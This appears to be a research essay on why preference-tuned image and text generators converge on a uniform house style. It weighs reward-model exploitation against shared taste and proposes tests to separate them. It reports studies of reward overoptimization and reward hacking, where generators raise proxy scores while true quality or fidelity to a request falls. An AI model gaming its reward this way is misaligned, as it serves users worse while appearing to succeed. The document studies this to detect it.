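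Even these preferences vary between people. Chamberlain cites an experiment that found large, stable differences between people in which rectangle proportions they liked. Hönekopp warns that most individual judges may not prefer average faces, even when averageness predicts a face's average rating.

If familiarity creates part of the shared preference, that preference may change as people see different things. In one experiment that Chamberlain describes, adults and four-year-olds both looked spontaneously at symmetrical patterns, but only the adults preferred them, and the experimenters suggest that exposure could explain this. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* found that people's shared environment influences how typical their taste in abstract images is. A generator's house style could therefore become popular partly because people see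 so much of it. A survey taken afterwards would be weak evidence that the generator had learned an existing taste, because the generator would have helped to produce the taste being measured.

A taste for the typical explains some house styles better than others. It would pull a generator toward typical outputs, such as the river metaphor for time. It explains oversaturated pictures less well, because they are more vivid than most photographs. Advertising may have led people to regard vivid color as typical of good photographs, but that claim would need its own evidence.

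For text, researchers can measure a response's typicality by the probability a language model assigns it before preference tuning. According to Skobelev and colleagues, *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang et al., 2025) used this measure and found that annotators favored the more probable response even when the two were matched on correctness. Correctness alone therefore does not explain the preference. But familiar sentences may be clearer, and readers may reasonably value clarity.

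Even a small bias of this kind can narrow the output considerably. Suppose that a response's reward is its quality, u(y), plus a bonus for typicality, α × ln p_ref(y), where the base model is also the reference model. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum under a KL penalty gives

p*(y) ∝ p_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × e^(u(y)/β)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The bonus raises the original odds between two equally good responses to the power 1 + α/β. Those odds would stay the same without it.

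In an invented example, α and β are both 0.1, and the base model writes a river metaphor nine times as often as an equally good thief metaphor. The bonus makes the river metaphor's score higher by 0.1 × ln 9, or 0.22 points, so raters choose it about 55 percent of the time. Tuning then changes the odds from 9 to 1 into 81 to 1, and the river metaphor's share rises from 90 to almost 99 percent.

More data would not remove typicality bias, because even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve it, as Skobelev and colleagues note. New raters would also slightly prefer the river, which matches its slightly higher score from the reward model, so this is not exploitation as defined for matters of taste. In that sense, typicality bias is a weak shared taste that optimization turns into near uniformity.

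### Disagreement among annotators

People who compare language models' outputs also often disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets in which several annotators compared each pair of responses. In MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, they disagreed about which response was better in about 39 percent of pairs. In HelpSteer2, which has three to five, they disagreed in 24 percent. These counts leave out pairs where the annotators had only slight preferences or saw ties.

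The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs to find out why people had disagreed. A pair could have more than one cause.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| A prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
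| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Most of the disagreement came from individual preferences, not careless annotators. The label for aesthetic taste covers disputes over creative writing, such as one over two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky". This label accounts for a modest share of the disputed pairs, but those pairs came from all kinds of request, so the share doesn't show that people usually agree about creative writing. Many of the disputes were caused by length and format, which are also part of a house style.

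Developers often record only the majority's choice, which understates this disagreement in the reward model's training data. Suppose 70 percent of people prefer response A and the developer keeps the majority vote of five random annotators. A will win about 84 percent of such votes, so a reward model trained on the results will learn a score difference of about 1.6 points, nearly double the 0.85 implied by people's actual choices. Under the KL formula, doubling every difference in score has the same effect as halving β. The reward model would overstate a real preference across the ordinary range of outputs, even if its scores had no narrow peak.

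Zhang and colleagues found that reward models favored one response over the other about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. This remained true when the researchers trained the models on every annotator's choice instead of the majority's, so majority voting cannot be the only cause. Even on pairs that most annotators had called a tie, one leading reward model gave the response it favored an average win probability of 76 percent. That figure is somewhat inflated because the favored response's probability can never be below 50 percent.

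A more basic objection is that some annotators may have no preference to record. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on survey research in which people gave nearly random answers to the same political question months apart. People may answer to be cooperative, or form a preference on the spot from whatever seems relevant. They may also choose one option in a direct comparison and then rate the other higher. A reward model could learn these effects of the question as if they were features people value.

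Ghafouri and colleagues recommend checking whether annotators give the same answer at different times and when the wording changes. In one of their analyses, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict for 18.6 percent of prompts. But the annotators were judging whether something was harmful, so the figure is weak evidence of how stable taste is.

The aesthetic studies suggest that much disagreement about art reflects real differences in taste. In Leder and colleagues' experiment, a woman's two ratings of the same artworks correlated at about 0.71 on average, while the ratings of two different women correlated at about 0.2. Random answers would have produced low correlations in both cases. Memory of the first session may have raised the first figure, though ratings for 100 artworks would be hard to remember after a week. Annotators who hurry through pairs of chatbot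 answers may be less consistent than these volunteers, who saw all the pictures before rating any.

The volunteers knew little about art, answering about 35 percent of the questions on an art quiz correctly, and Wu and colleagues' contractors had no special training. Both groups may represent ordinary users better than critics would, but studying them can't show whether learning more about pictures would move people's tastes toward a house style or away from it.

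### Blind ratings of machine-made work

People can like machine-made pictures when they don't know where the pictures came from. In a second experiment, Vessel and colleagues used a neural network to apply the styles of existing artworks to photographs. They first asked participants about their memories, interests and identities, then made 20 pictures for each person from related photographs. One participant with fond memories of a trip to Helsinki, for example, received a colorful picture of a landmark there. Participants each rated their own 20 pictures, 20 made for another participant, 20 generic ones and 20 real artworks.

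The analysis covered 40 people, none of whom had been told beforehand that some pictures were artificial. They rated the pictures made for them higher than those made for someone else, and about as high as the real artworks. The researchers had matched the styles in the two personalized sets, so a difference in style cannot explain why people preferred the pictures made for them to those made for someone else.

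This result shows that a machine-made picture can compete with human work, but it does not show that people like the house style of a preference-tuned generator. The network's styles came from many artworks, and the researchers chose the combinations that looked most like real art. The result is also a reason to be cautious about votes on generated pictures, since people may choose one because its subject means something to them.

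Writing can become less varied even as individual pieces get higher ratings. Skobelev and colleagues cite Doshi and Hauser (2024), who found that help from generative AI can improve the ratings of individual stories while making the stories more alike. They also cite Padmakumar and He (2024), who found that people who wrote essays with InstructGPT, a preference-tuned model, produced less varied content. As with the repeated character names, comparing stories in pairs would not reveal this loss of variety.

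### Liking one picture and wanting many

Suppose someone slightly prefers glossy pictures to matte ones but tires of either style with repetition. The first glossy picture is worth 1 point to this person, the first matte one is worth 0.9, and each further picture in the same style is worth 10 percent less than the one before. Ten glossy pictures are then worth about 6.5 points in total, while five of each style are worth about 7.8. If this person compared one glossy and one matte picture before tiring of either style, they would choose the glossy one. A reward model trained on such choices would be right about every pair, but a generator that always followed it would produce only glossy pictures, which this person would value less than an even mix.

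The example depends on the assumption that people tire of a style as well as a subject. If changes of subject kept the pictures interesting, people might lose very little from a uniform style. Many people read long series by one author or decorate a house in one style, so variety in style is not always an advantage.

A request for variety doesn't prove that people would enjoy it. People who choose ten pictures in advance may expect to tire of a favorite style sooner than they would, and so pick a few pictures that disappoint them. To measure the value of variety, a study would have to record people's enjoyment as they viewed either a uniform or a varied set.

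The order in which people see pictures can affect how they judge them. *Beauty in abstract paintings* (Mallon, Redies and Hayn-Leichsenring, 2014) found that a painting seemed less beautiful after paintings that viewers had rated more beautiful, and more beautiful after ones they had rated less beautiful. This contrast effect is different from growing tired of a style, but it does show that a picture's appeal depends partly on the pictures seen before it, whereas a reward model gives a picture the same score regardless of order.

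Mallon and colleagues also had to divide their participants into seven groups because their preferences differed so much. A generator that serves a whole population has to deal with such differences even if each person wants only one style. If one person wanted only sketches and another only oil paintings, the generator would have to provide both.

### How much convergence shared taste can explain

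The variance figures allow a rough estimate of how well one common favorite can serve a population. Suppose a generator has several candidate pictures. It can give everyone the candidate with the highest average rating or give each person their own favorite. If shared and private taste are independent and roughly normally distributed, the common favorite achieves this fraction of the possible improvement over a random candidate:

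√(1 − private share)

The fraction is about 80 percent for faces and 51 percent for abstract art, using Leder and colleagues' figures for people judging by their own taste. It is 40 percent for the middle half of Hönekopp's faces. A common favorite in art is therefore much better than a random choice, but it provides only about half the benefit of knowing each person's taste perfectly.

People can be divided even about a clearly popular picture. Suppose one artwork's average rating is one standard deviation of shared taste above another's. With the same figures and assumptions, about 66 percent of people would have a stable preference for the higher-rated artwork, compared with 82 percent for faces. If a reward model accurately reflected the 66 percent, and the two artworks started out equally common, tuning with a β of 0.1 would give the favorite more than 99 percent of their combined output,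 so the roughly one-third of people who preferred the other would almost never see it.

Shared taste can thus explain which style a generator converges on, but not why so few other styles remain. As in the 51 to 49 example, training can follow a weak shared preference even when most of the stable variation in taste is private.

These estimates apply to faces and abstract paintings, rated mostly by young adults in Germany and Austria. People might disagree much less about glossy and matte versions of the same picture, as the vases suggest, or much more. The uncertainty is greater for prose, because the annotation studies count disagreements without dividing the variance into shared and private parts. Researchers could measure that split by having readers rate the same stories in different styles more than once, with enough time between sessions for them to forget their first answers.

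## Tests that separate exploitation from shared taste

Accurate and inaccurate rewards can both make a generator's output less varied, so a test that separates them has to measure something other than variety. The most direct tests compare people's choices with those that a reward model's scores predict. Other tests change the raters, the training data or the request to see whether the style persists.

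### Scores from independent judges

A developer can save copies of a generator at intervals during tuning and score each copy's outputs twice, once with the training reward and once with an independent judge not used in training. Under exploitation, the independent score should lag behind the training reward and may eventually fall. Both scores should rise together under shared taste, or if optimization has merely concentrated the output. Common origin predicts that judges built from the same data or base network as the reward model will agree with it more than other judges do, but it does not predict whether the two scores will diverge.

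*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this divergence in language models. Human votes were too expensive, so the researchers replaced people with a reward model of six billion parameters, the gold model. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these labels. They then optimized responses for a proxy's score and checked them with the gold model. Both scores rose at first, but with more optimization the proxy score kept rising while the gold score fell.

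One of their methods, best-of-n sampling, generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score followed

gold score = d × (a − b × d)

where the original model scores zero, and a and b depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back to zero at d = a/b. The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for values up to 60,000.

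Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, reward hacking begins only beyond d = a/b, where the true score falls below its starting level. But in matters of taste, exploitation can begin before the true score peaks, as soon as the proxy score rises more than the gold model's score.

A shortfall can also come from measurement error. Suppose a proxy score is the true score plus independent random noise with the same variance as the true score. Outputs that score 2 points above average on the proxy will average only 1 point above average on the true score, because some of them owe their high proxy scores to luck. Gao and colleagues show that under this kind of noise, the true score would still rise whenever the proxy score did. They observed a fall, which therefore needs another cause, and they attribute it mainly to the proxy extrapolating poorly to outputs unlike its training data. A fall in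 the independent score is thus stronger evidence of an overrated style than a shortfall alone.

How soon the scores part depends on how much preference data the reward model had. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model that the true improvement cannot exceed

σ × √( 2 × min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) )

Here σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the KL divergence that training allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the reference model cannot raise this ceiling, though the proxy score may still go up. More data raises the ceiling slowly. With p at 1, going from one million comparisons to ten million raises it by about 8 percent.

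In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, a formula of this shape explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation. The proof assumes that knowing the quality of one response does not help predict the quality of another, but reward models generalize between similar responses. A developer can therefore use the formula to decide how the KL budget should grow with the data, but not to set a safe limit for a particular image generator.

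Both experiments use a simpler standard than human taste. The gold model is right by definition, but people can be wrong about what they want. Gao and colleagues warn that labelers may choose outputs that only appear to match their intent, an error their experiment leaves out. They also warn that separate reward models may have correlated errors, in which case a second model's score could keep rising along with a faulty reward.

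### Judges with a common bias

Image judges share some errors. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) measures one of them with ProtoBias, a benchmark of 45,400 pairs of pictures. Each prompt names a broad category and one detail that is easy to check. One might ask for an animal near a pond with exactly one small branch in the background. One picture shows a cockroach and the correct branch, while the other shows a cat and gets the branch wrong. A judge passes if it gives the correct but less typical picture the higher score.

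Six people judged a sample of 900 pairs, and the table compares their majority choices with the automatic judges' scores.

| Judge | Animals | People | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 91% | 86% | 82% |
| PickScore | 32% | 34% | 31% |
| HPSv2 | 25% | 38% | 38% |
| CLIPScore | 25% | 28% | 32% |
| ImageReward | 52% | 48% | 62% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 51% | 54% |

A judge that couldn't detect the wrong detail and didn't favor typical pictures would be right about half the time. PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore were right much less often, so they evidently score typical pictures higher. The accuracy of ImageReward and GPT-5 was mostly close to 50%, which could mean that they miss many errors, or that they detect some errors and overrate typical pictures in other pairs. Correct and incorrect pictures scored almost the same on two automatic measures of image quality, so better rendering is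 unlikely to explain the result.

People were asked which picture matched the prompt, not which they liked more. The benchmark therefore shows that these judges confuse typicality with accuracy, but it doesn't measure how much people enjoy typical pictures. Its evaluators were also a small group of researchers and graduate students.

Roy and colleagues trained their own judge on similar pairs, and it passed 91 to 98 percent of the time. Its agreement with people, corrected for chance, was still only 0.18 to 0.23 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This is partly because the statistic tends to be low when both sides nearly always give the same answer. Even so, passing a test for one known bias does not make a judge reliable in general.

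In *Bias at the End of the Score*, a CVPR audit, Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) found another set of shared errors. To raise a reward model's score, they adjusted only the random noise from which each picture starts and left the image generators unchanged. This shows directly which changes a reward model scores more highly. As a control, they also optimized for fine visual detail, a target that was not trained on data about people.

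When prompts did not specify race, optimizing for HPS or ImageReward turned more than 80 percent of pictures of Black people into pictures that a classifier labeled as white. Optimizing for ImageReward also turned over 39 percent of pictures labeled female into pictures labeled male, and optimizing for CLIP did the same to over 26 percent. Optimizing for PickScore raised the share of pictures that a classifier flagged as sexual by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

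A developer who tuned a generator on HPS and checked it with ImageReward could therefore lose most of the Black people in its pictures without seeing a problem in either score. The underlying network is one likely source of this bias. *Neutral Reward Filtering for Fair Offline-to-Online Diffusion Alignment* reports that reward models based on CLIP encode perceived demographics in their visual features, and proposes removing those features before calculating the reward. Magid and colleagues also found that scores for pictures of people at work correlated with the actual share of women in each occupation, which suggests that the reward models have learned what is common as well as what is good.

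The audit does not show that these rewards differ from their raters' preferences. If the raters preferred pictures of white people, a reward model could reproduce that bias accurately. Its score would still be a poor measure of image quality, and an independent judge with the same bias would not reveal the problem.

### New raters and repeated exposure

Votes from new raters avoid some of these shared errors. Each rater sees a tuned and an untuned output for the same prompt, unlabeled and in random order. The researcher then compares the tuned outputs' share of the votes with the share that the reward scores predict. It helps to recruit one group that resembles the original annotators and another from a different population.

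Exploitation predicts that the votes will fall short of the scores in both groups. Shared taste predicts that the votes will match the scores in both, and so does concentration by optimization, even if the match is only 51 to 49. If the votes match in the first group but not in the second, the reward reflects its annotators' taste, but that taste is not general. Common origin makes no prediction about votes, since several companies can copy a popular style as easily as an unpopular one.

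Smaller differences take more votes to detect. One hundred independent votes are enough to distinguish 60 percent from 88 percent. But 2,500 votes still leave a standard error of one percentage point, so distinguishing 52 percent from 55 takes thousands. Many votes from one rater provide less information than the same number from different people.

New raters can also mislead because they have seen generated pictures before. Some may reject a glossy picture because they recognize it as machine-made, much as readers became wary of "delve". A researcher could measure this by randomly assigning people to see either house-style or varied pictures for several weeks, then having both groups vote on the same pairs. If the house-style group likes the style less, its appeal fades with exposure, and the reward model may still have predicted first impressions correctly. If that group likes it more,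 exposure has helped create the taste. Exploitation concerns first impressions too, so a test for it needs votes cast before the exposure.

Agreement with new raters shows only that a reward model matches taste at the time of the vote. *We Built a Salon, We Called It Alignment* gives the hypothetical example of a reward model trained on Parisian taste in the 1860s, which would have scored Manet's *Olympia* below the average academic painting. New Parisian raters would presumably have agreed. The paper argues that optimizing for present preferences alone cannot produce a new artistic movement, which is a reason to want more variety even when the reward is accurate.

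### Retraining the reward model

A developer can also retrain the reward model and check whether the same style still scores highest. Changing only the random seed, which sets the model's random starting point and the order of its data, tests whether the result was an accident of one training run. Collecting new comparisons from the same raters tests whether it depended on the particular comparisons sampled. Biases from the raters or the base network could survive both changes, so the developer can test for them by using new raters and then a different base network. Tuning a fresh copy of the generator on each version of the reward model shows whether the style returns.

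If the style comes from exploitation, it should lose its lead once the retraining replaces the faulty part of the reward model. If it comes from shared taste, it should keep its lead throughout. If it comes from a common origin, it should appear with the shared data or network and disappear when they change.

Concentration by optimization should narrow the output in every run, but not always to the same style. Suppose 51 percent of people prefer glossy pictures, and each version of the reward model learns from 1,000 independent votes between glossy and matte ones. About a quarter of these samples will have a majority for matte. A generator trained against a reward model from one of those samples, with a very weak KL penalty, would become uniformly matte, although the reward's only fault is a small sampling error. A style that changes between runs is therefore weak evidence of exploitation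 when people are almost evenly divided.

A style that persists under a new seed may still come from a fault in the comparisons, so tests that change the data or the raters are more informative. Training longer on the old data is probably a poor substitute for new data. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, four passes over the same comparisons gave no better gold scores than one, but four times as many comparisons improved the scores substantially.

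### Choosing between whole sets

A researcher can test whether a uniform style bothers people by asking raters to choose between two sets of pictures made from the same prompts, one from the tuned generator and one from a more varied version. To test for a house style, the researcher should include a range of subjects in each set, because a set showing only teapots would mostly test variety within one prompt.

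A loss of variety is easier to see in a set of pictures than in a single one. If 98 percent of a generator's pictures are glossy, nine random pictures will all be glossy about 83 percent of the time. If 51 percent are glossy, that will happen about 0.2 percent of the time. A rater who saw only one picture from each generator could hardly tell the two generators apart.

Concentration by optimization predicts that the tuned generator will win votes on single pictures, perhaps narrowly, but may lose votes on sets. Shared taste predicts that it will also win on single pictures, and on sets if people consistently want the style. Exploitation predicts that it will do poorly even on single pictures, so developers need both kinds of vote to tell these three explanations apart. Common origin predicts that a set drawn from several companies' generators will be little more varied than a set from one.

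People may choose more variety than they later enjoy, so it is safer to have them use one set of outputs for a while before they rate it. The varied set may also contain more mistakes, which would lead people to prefer the uniform set for reasons unrelated to style.

### Restoring variety

The last comparison starts with a generator that has already converged. The developer restores some variety, for example with a stronger KL penalty or a bonus for unusual outputs, and measures how far the reward and people's votes fall. Suppose the reward falls by one point on the Bradley–Terry scale, which predicts that the more varied pictures will win about 27 percent of votes against the originals. If they win 27 percent, voters prefer the old style about as much as the reward predicts, but if they win 48 percent, the reward overstated that preference.

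If optimization narrowed a generator's outputs, neither the reward nor the votes should fall much, because many discarded outputs were almost as good. If the generator lost variety because it shares an origin with its competitors, it would become less like them, with no particular effect on votes. D²-Align fits the exploitation pattern because its pictures won more votes than those of generators with higher HPS-v2.1 scores.

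The method of restoring variety can bias the result in either direction. If it added noise or distorted the drawing, the varied pictures would get fewer votes and the original style would look more popular than it is. If it also corrected mistakes, the varied pictures would get more votes. New poses and backgrounds do not test whether people want a different surface style. The cleanest test would edit one feature, such as gloss, and leave the rest of each picture unchanged, much as OpenAI compared responses with and without goblins.

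### Requests for unconventional pictures

In *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested how generators and reward models handle requests for dark, blurred or unhappy pictures. They had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary captions so that each asked for two to four qualities that annotators usually mark down, such as dim lighting or clashing colors. One prompt describes a dimly lit street with a barely visible red bus that evokes loneliness and anxiety.

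Each generator made one picture from the original caption and one from the rewritten prompt. HPSv3 scored both against the original caption. A large drop in score from the first picture to the second suggests that the generator produced something unconventional.

| Generator | Ordinary prompt | Unconventional prompt |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| DanceFlux (FLUX tuned on HPS-v2.1 and CLIP) | 13.9 | 12.8 |
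| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 11.7 | 6.5 |
| The same model tuned on PickScore | 13.5 | 10.7 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| Playground 2.5 (aesthetically tuned, same family) | 11.3 | 7.1 |
| Nano Banana (Google) | 12.1 | 2.7 |

DanceFlux changed its pictures least. In about 64 percent of cases, its picture for the unconventional prompt matched that prompt no better than its ordinary picture did. A large vision-language model made these judgments, which agreed strongly with human ratings when checked. FLUX.1-dev's larger drop shows that the model could deviate more before this tuning.

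The effect varied across models. Playground's score dropped by about as much as Stable Diffusion XL's, and the version tuned on PickScore showed no significant drop from its base model in how often it followed the unconventional prompts. Nano Banana matched FLUX.1-dev on ordinary prompts and deviated far more when asked to, so a generator can evidently do both.

The researchers also used reward models to score both pictures against the unconventional prompt. The picture that follows the prompt should get the higher score.

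| Judge | Higher score for the picture that fits the request |
|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 38% |
| HPSv2.1 | 57% |
| ImageReward | 76% |
| PickScore | 85% |
| CLIP-L | 91% |
| BLIP-L | 97% |

CLIP and BLIP, a similar network, were not trained on human preferences, and their results show that the prompts were not too complicated for models of this kind. Several of the reward models are adapted from these two networks, so preference training seems to have weakened an ability that the original networks had. The loss was much greater in HPSv3 than in PickScore.

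Guo and colleagues report a similar result for emotion in a conference poster. They edited the same face to look angry, afraid or sad. When the prompt specified anger, HPSv3 still scored the happy version highest 81 percent of the time, while BLIP scored the angry version highest 96 percent of the time.

HPSv3 gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* a score of 5.23 and Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* only 1.73. Guo and colleagues compare the Munch score with about 10 to 15 for typical "high-aesthetic" AI images, which the poster calls AI clip art. This comparison is weaker evidence than the tests with requests. A Bradley–Terry model learns differences between outputs for the same prompt, so scores for different prompts may not be comparable. HPSv3 was also trained mainly on photographs and generated pictures, and people might prefer the clip art to the famous paintings in a blind vote. The scores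 for the lonely bus can be compared more directly because both pictures had the same prompt. HPSv3 gave 14.56 to the clear, ordinary picture and 11.89 to the one that the prompt described.

### Majority taste and explicit requests

One reply is that a product needs a default style when the user gives no instructions, and that pleasing most people is a sensible choice. A developer may also regard blur and distortion as technical flaws that few users want. Guo and colleagues accept that a system may follow general preferences by default, but answer that clarity is the only one of their twelve qualities whose absence could count as a technical flaw, and that photographers blur pictures deliberately. They also object to sacrificing a minority's experience for the majority's, and compare a generator that overrides requests to photo-editing software that restricts the user's choice of style.

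A default and an override differ partly in how much information is available about what the user wants. A default is a guess about what someone wants when they haven't said, and other people's average taste is good evidence for that guess. An explicit request replaces most of this evidence. Even if 90 percent of people prefer bright pictures, the same may not be true of people who ask for a dark one. A score that ranks a bright picture higher after such a request probably overstates how much the person who asked would like it.

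One of the better tests is to ask a generator for a picture that departs from its usual style. Shared taste predicts that the generator will drop its conventional default when asked. Concentration by optimization also predicts compliance, because an accurate reward takes the prompt into account, but the compliant pictures may all look alike. Exploitation predicts that the generator will keep its usual look even when the request rules it out, because the reward model still scores that look highly. Under common origin, generators with the same reward model or data should fail to follow the same requests.

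The reward model may still be faithful to its raters. Magid and colleagues report that HPSv2's annotators ranked pictures for prompts other people had written, and that image quality took precedence over matching the text, while PickScore's data came from users choosing between pictures for their own prompts. People who wrote a prompt may care more about whether the picture follows it, which could be one reason PickScore did better in Guo and colleagues' test. The two models differ in other ways, so this is only a suggestion. If it is right, the problem is that HPSv2's data came from the wrong people, and votes by the same annotators would not reveal it.

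The test also depends on the prompts, which a language model wrote. Some combine several kinds of damage that few real users would request together. Ordinary users' requests for muted color or plain prose would better show how often the problem occurs.

### Predictions compared

| Test | Exploitation | Shared taste | Concentration by optimization | Common origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judges | Scores lag behind the reward and may fall | Scores rise with the reward | Scores rise with the reward while variety falls | Judges with the same data or network agree most |
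| New raters | Votes fall short of the prediction | Votes match in several populations | Votes match, even if the margin is small | No prediction |
| Retrained reward models | The style loses its lead when the faulty part changes | The style keeps its lead | Output always narrows, but a near-tied winner may change | The style follows the shared data or network |
| Whole sets | Votes on single outputs already fall short | Uniform sets win if people want the style consistently | Uniform sets may lose despite winning singly | Mixing companies' models adds little variety |
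| Restored variety | Votes fall less than the reward predicts | Votes fall as predicted | Neither falls much | The model resembles its competitors less |
| Requested deviation | The usual look persists against the request | The look gives way on request | Outputs comply but look alike | Related models ignore the same requests |

### Weighing several results

Suppose, for illustration, that convergence on one style has a probability of 0.95 under exploitation and 0.80 under a faithful reward, which includes both shared taste and concentration by optimization. The likelihood ratio is about 1.19, so observing convergence raises the probability of exploitation from 50 percent to only about 54 percent.

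Next, a developer restores variety and holds a blind vote. The more varied pictures win far more often than the reward scores predict. Suppose this result has a probability of 0.60 under exploitation and 0.15 under a faithful reward. With a faithful reward, it might happen because the raters were an unusual group. The ratio is 4, and multiplying it by the first ratio gives odds of 4.75 to 1 in favor of exploitation, or a probability of about 83 percent.

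A second vote with the same result justifies multiplying the odds by 4 again, to 19 to 1 or 95 percent, only if the two votes could go wrong independently. Suppose both groups of raters came from a forum whose members dislike anything that looks machine-made. If the first vote went against the house style, the second probably would too, even under a faithful reward. If the probability of the second result, given the first, is 0.90 under exploitation and 0.75 under a faithful reward, the second vote multiplies the odds by only 1.2. The probability of exploitation after both votes is then about 85 percent.

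The same correction applies when tests seem to show that a reward model is sound. High scores from HPSv2, PickScore and CLIP for a tuned generator's typical-looking pictures amount to much less than three independent confirmations, because all three models did worse than chance on ProtoBias, and HPSv2 and PickScore are adapted from CLIP. A vote by people who wrote their own prompts would add more evidence than a fourth automatic judge from the same family.
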